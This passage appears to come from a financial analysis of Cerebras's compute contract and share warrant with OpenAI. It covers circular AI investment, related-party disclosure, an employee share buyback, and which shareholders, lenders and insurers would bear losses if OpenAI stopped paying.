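OpenAI's Cerebras shares are a poor reserve because they lose value when OpenAI is in trouble and most needs money. On 4 December, after the reports about OpenAI's own sales, its stake lost about $230 million in value, assuming it still owned all the shares.

Vamvakidis and Wu describe how a failure could spread further. If a company that has received investment runs into trouble, its suppliers can expect less revenue, its investors' stakes fall in value, and the debt behind the deals becomes less secure. Wu called the effect of such deals a "triple whammy", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

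Cerebras is a small part of this network, and its loan from OpenAI is one of the less risky links. The larger risk to Cerebras is that it shares OpenAI as a customer with companies that have far more debt. OpenAI's commitments to other suppliers could leave it short of money, which would hurt Cerebras even if its own contract was sensible.

### The replies to the critics

Activant Capital, which invests in technology companies, argues that circular deals are "best understood through the lens of strategy and necessity". This fits Cerebras fairly well. Cerebras needed a large customer and the cash to build for it, and OpenAI wanted faster answers than its other chips could provide. Cerebras could not afford much of a discount, so it offered shares. Activant has reason to view such deals favourably, but critics would have to explain what else a small supplier could have offered.

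The strongest reply to the charge that Cerebras is buying its own revenue is that the cash comes from its customer, OpenAI. But that cash doesn't necessarily come from OpenAI's users. In October 2025 The American Prospect cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that OpenAI's revenue would cover 47% of its $26 billion of operating expenses in 2026, with vendor financing and other outside money covering the rest. OpenAI has far exceeded the roughly $12 billion of revenue this implied, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. But it is still losing money and raising more from investors, who have included Nvidia, Cerebras's largest competitor. Some of what OpenAI pays Cerebras may therefore have come from Nvidia.

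Defenders can also argue that the deal differs from round-tripping because OpenAI sells the computing to users. Customers pay for Ultrafast mode and can stop buying it. It is still uncertain whether enough of them will want it to use all 750 megawatts.

Disclosure is the other main defence. Cerebras has published the warrant's size, price and main conditions, and it subtracts the value of the shares from revenue. The telecom equipment makers' loans did not reduce their reported sales. Cerebras weakens this defence by asking investors to judge it on core revenue, which adds the deduction back. It has also withheld how many shares go with each delivery and how much OpenAI had to pay for the June shares to vest without the $40 billion condition, so investors can see that OpenAI gets a discount but can't calculate it exactly.

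### Related-party disclosure and personal holdings

Cerebras describes the OpenAI contract, loan and warrant in the related-party transactions section of its prospectus. That section covers transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, an owner of more than 5% of the company, or someone closely connected to them has a material interest. It is meant to show investors where an insider might have influenced a deal for private benefit.

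It isn't obvious which of these categories applied to OpenAI. Its vested shares in May 2026 were about 2% of the shares expected after the offering, and only the unvested part of the warrant could take it above 5%. Cerebras gives no reason in that section for including OpenAI. It may have counted the whole warrant, or chosen to disclose more than it had to about its most important customer.

Cerebras says it believes that all the transactions in the section were on terms comparable to "arm's-length transactions", meaning deals between unconnected parties acting in their own interests. The section cites no independent valuation. The claim is plausible for the original contract, because OpenAI had no Cerebras shares when it negotiated. But any new agreement, such as one on delivery dates for the additional 1.25 gigawatts, will be between Cerebras and one of its larger shareholders.

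The same section shows that the timing of the contract mattered to insiders and employees. In December 2025, the month it signed with OpenAI, Cerebras bought 2.16 million of its shares from employees for $78.1 million. At the price investors paid a few weeks later, those shares would have been worth $192 million. The chief financial officer and chief operating officer each sold about $1.0 million of stock in the buyback, so they also missed the later price increase. Benchmark, the venture capital firm of Cerebras director Eric Vishria, invested $225 million in the January round. Its shares from that round were worth $468 million at the public offering price in May.

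A separate question is whether OpenAI's leaders own or have owned Cerebras shares themselves, since an executive with a personal stake could profit from a large OpenAI order even if it wasn't good for OpenAI. Cerebras names no OpenAI executive as a shareholder in its account of the OpenAI relationship.

That omission doesn't show that they have no shares, because the disclosure rule applies to insiders and large shareholders of Cerebras, not to an OpenAI executive with a small stake. OpenAI is private and publishes no equivalent document. If it lists its shares in 2027, it will have to describe its own related-party transactions. But US rules generally exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, so a modest personal holding in Cerebras might still not be disclosed.

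### Who bears the loss if demand falls short

OpenAI would bear the first losses if people bought less fast AI than it expected, because it would still owe its take-or-pay fees. In practice, the loss would fall on OpenAI's investors, including Nvidia, as long as OpenAI could pay. They would get a little of it back through OpenAI's Cerebras shares, if those still had much value.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Cerebras's shareholders would be next in line to bear the losses. Suppose it stopped at the end of 2027, just after Cerebras had delivered the second 250 megawatts. OpenAI would have paid around $2 billion for a year of the first 250 megawatts, and Cerebras would have spent an estimated $4.0 billion to $5.3 billion on machines for both batches. Even if all of OpenAI's fees had gone towards the machines, Cerebras would still have to recover some $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion of their cost from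 other customers, at whatever price they would pay.

Cerebras would also have data centres to pay for. By June 2026 it owed about $4.4 billion on current and future leases. It had $6.7 billion in cash that month, enough to cover them, but it plans to spend much of that money on machines. OpenAI would keep the shares that had already vested. If OpenAI went bankrupt, its creditors could sell them, probably at a low price, which would further hurt other shareholders.

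Public investors who paid $185 a share in May had lost 43% by 4 December, even though OpenAI had not missed any reported payment. Early investors who paid $36.23 a share in autumn 2025 still had almost three times their money.

Cerebras's creditors would lose money only if its losses exceeded its shareholders' equity. OpenAI and the banks have claims on particular assets, so landlords and suppliers would probably recover less than they would. A landlord that had borrowed to build a data centre for Cerebras might then be unable to repay its lenders.

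The Federal Reserve has begun to trace who those lenders are across the industry. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds are among the holders of the riskier data-centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers. Some of the eventual losses could therefore fall on people who have a life insurance policy or a bond fund but no direct stake in Cerebras.

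The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion in leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that seven large technology companies don't report as debt on their balance sheets. The total is a maximum, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only about 4% of it is guarantees for other companies. That is roughly $120 billion, most of which would be Nvidia's promise in Ohio. Neither Cerebras nor OpenAI is among the seven, and Cerebras's leases are tiny compared with the more than $1 trillion of future leases the Fed counted.

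If OpenAI is the tenant in Ohio and defaults, Nvidia could have to pay up to $105 billion to cover OpenAI's rent, but it has a $5 trillion business to absorb the loss. Cerebras's filings show no guarantees on OpenAI's behalf, but losing OpenAI's payments could threaten the company.
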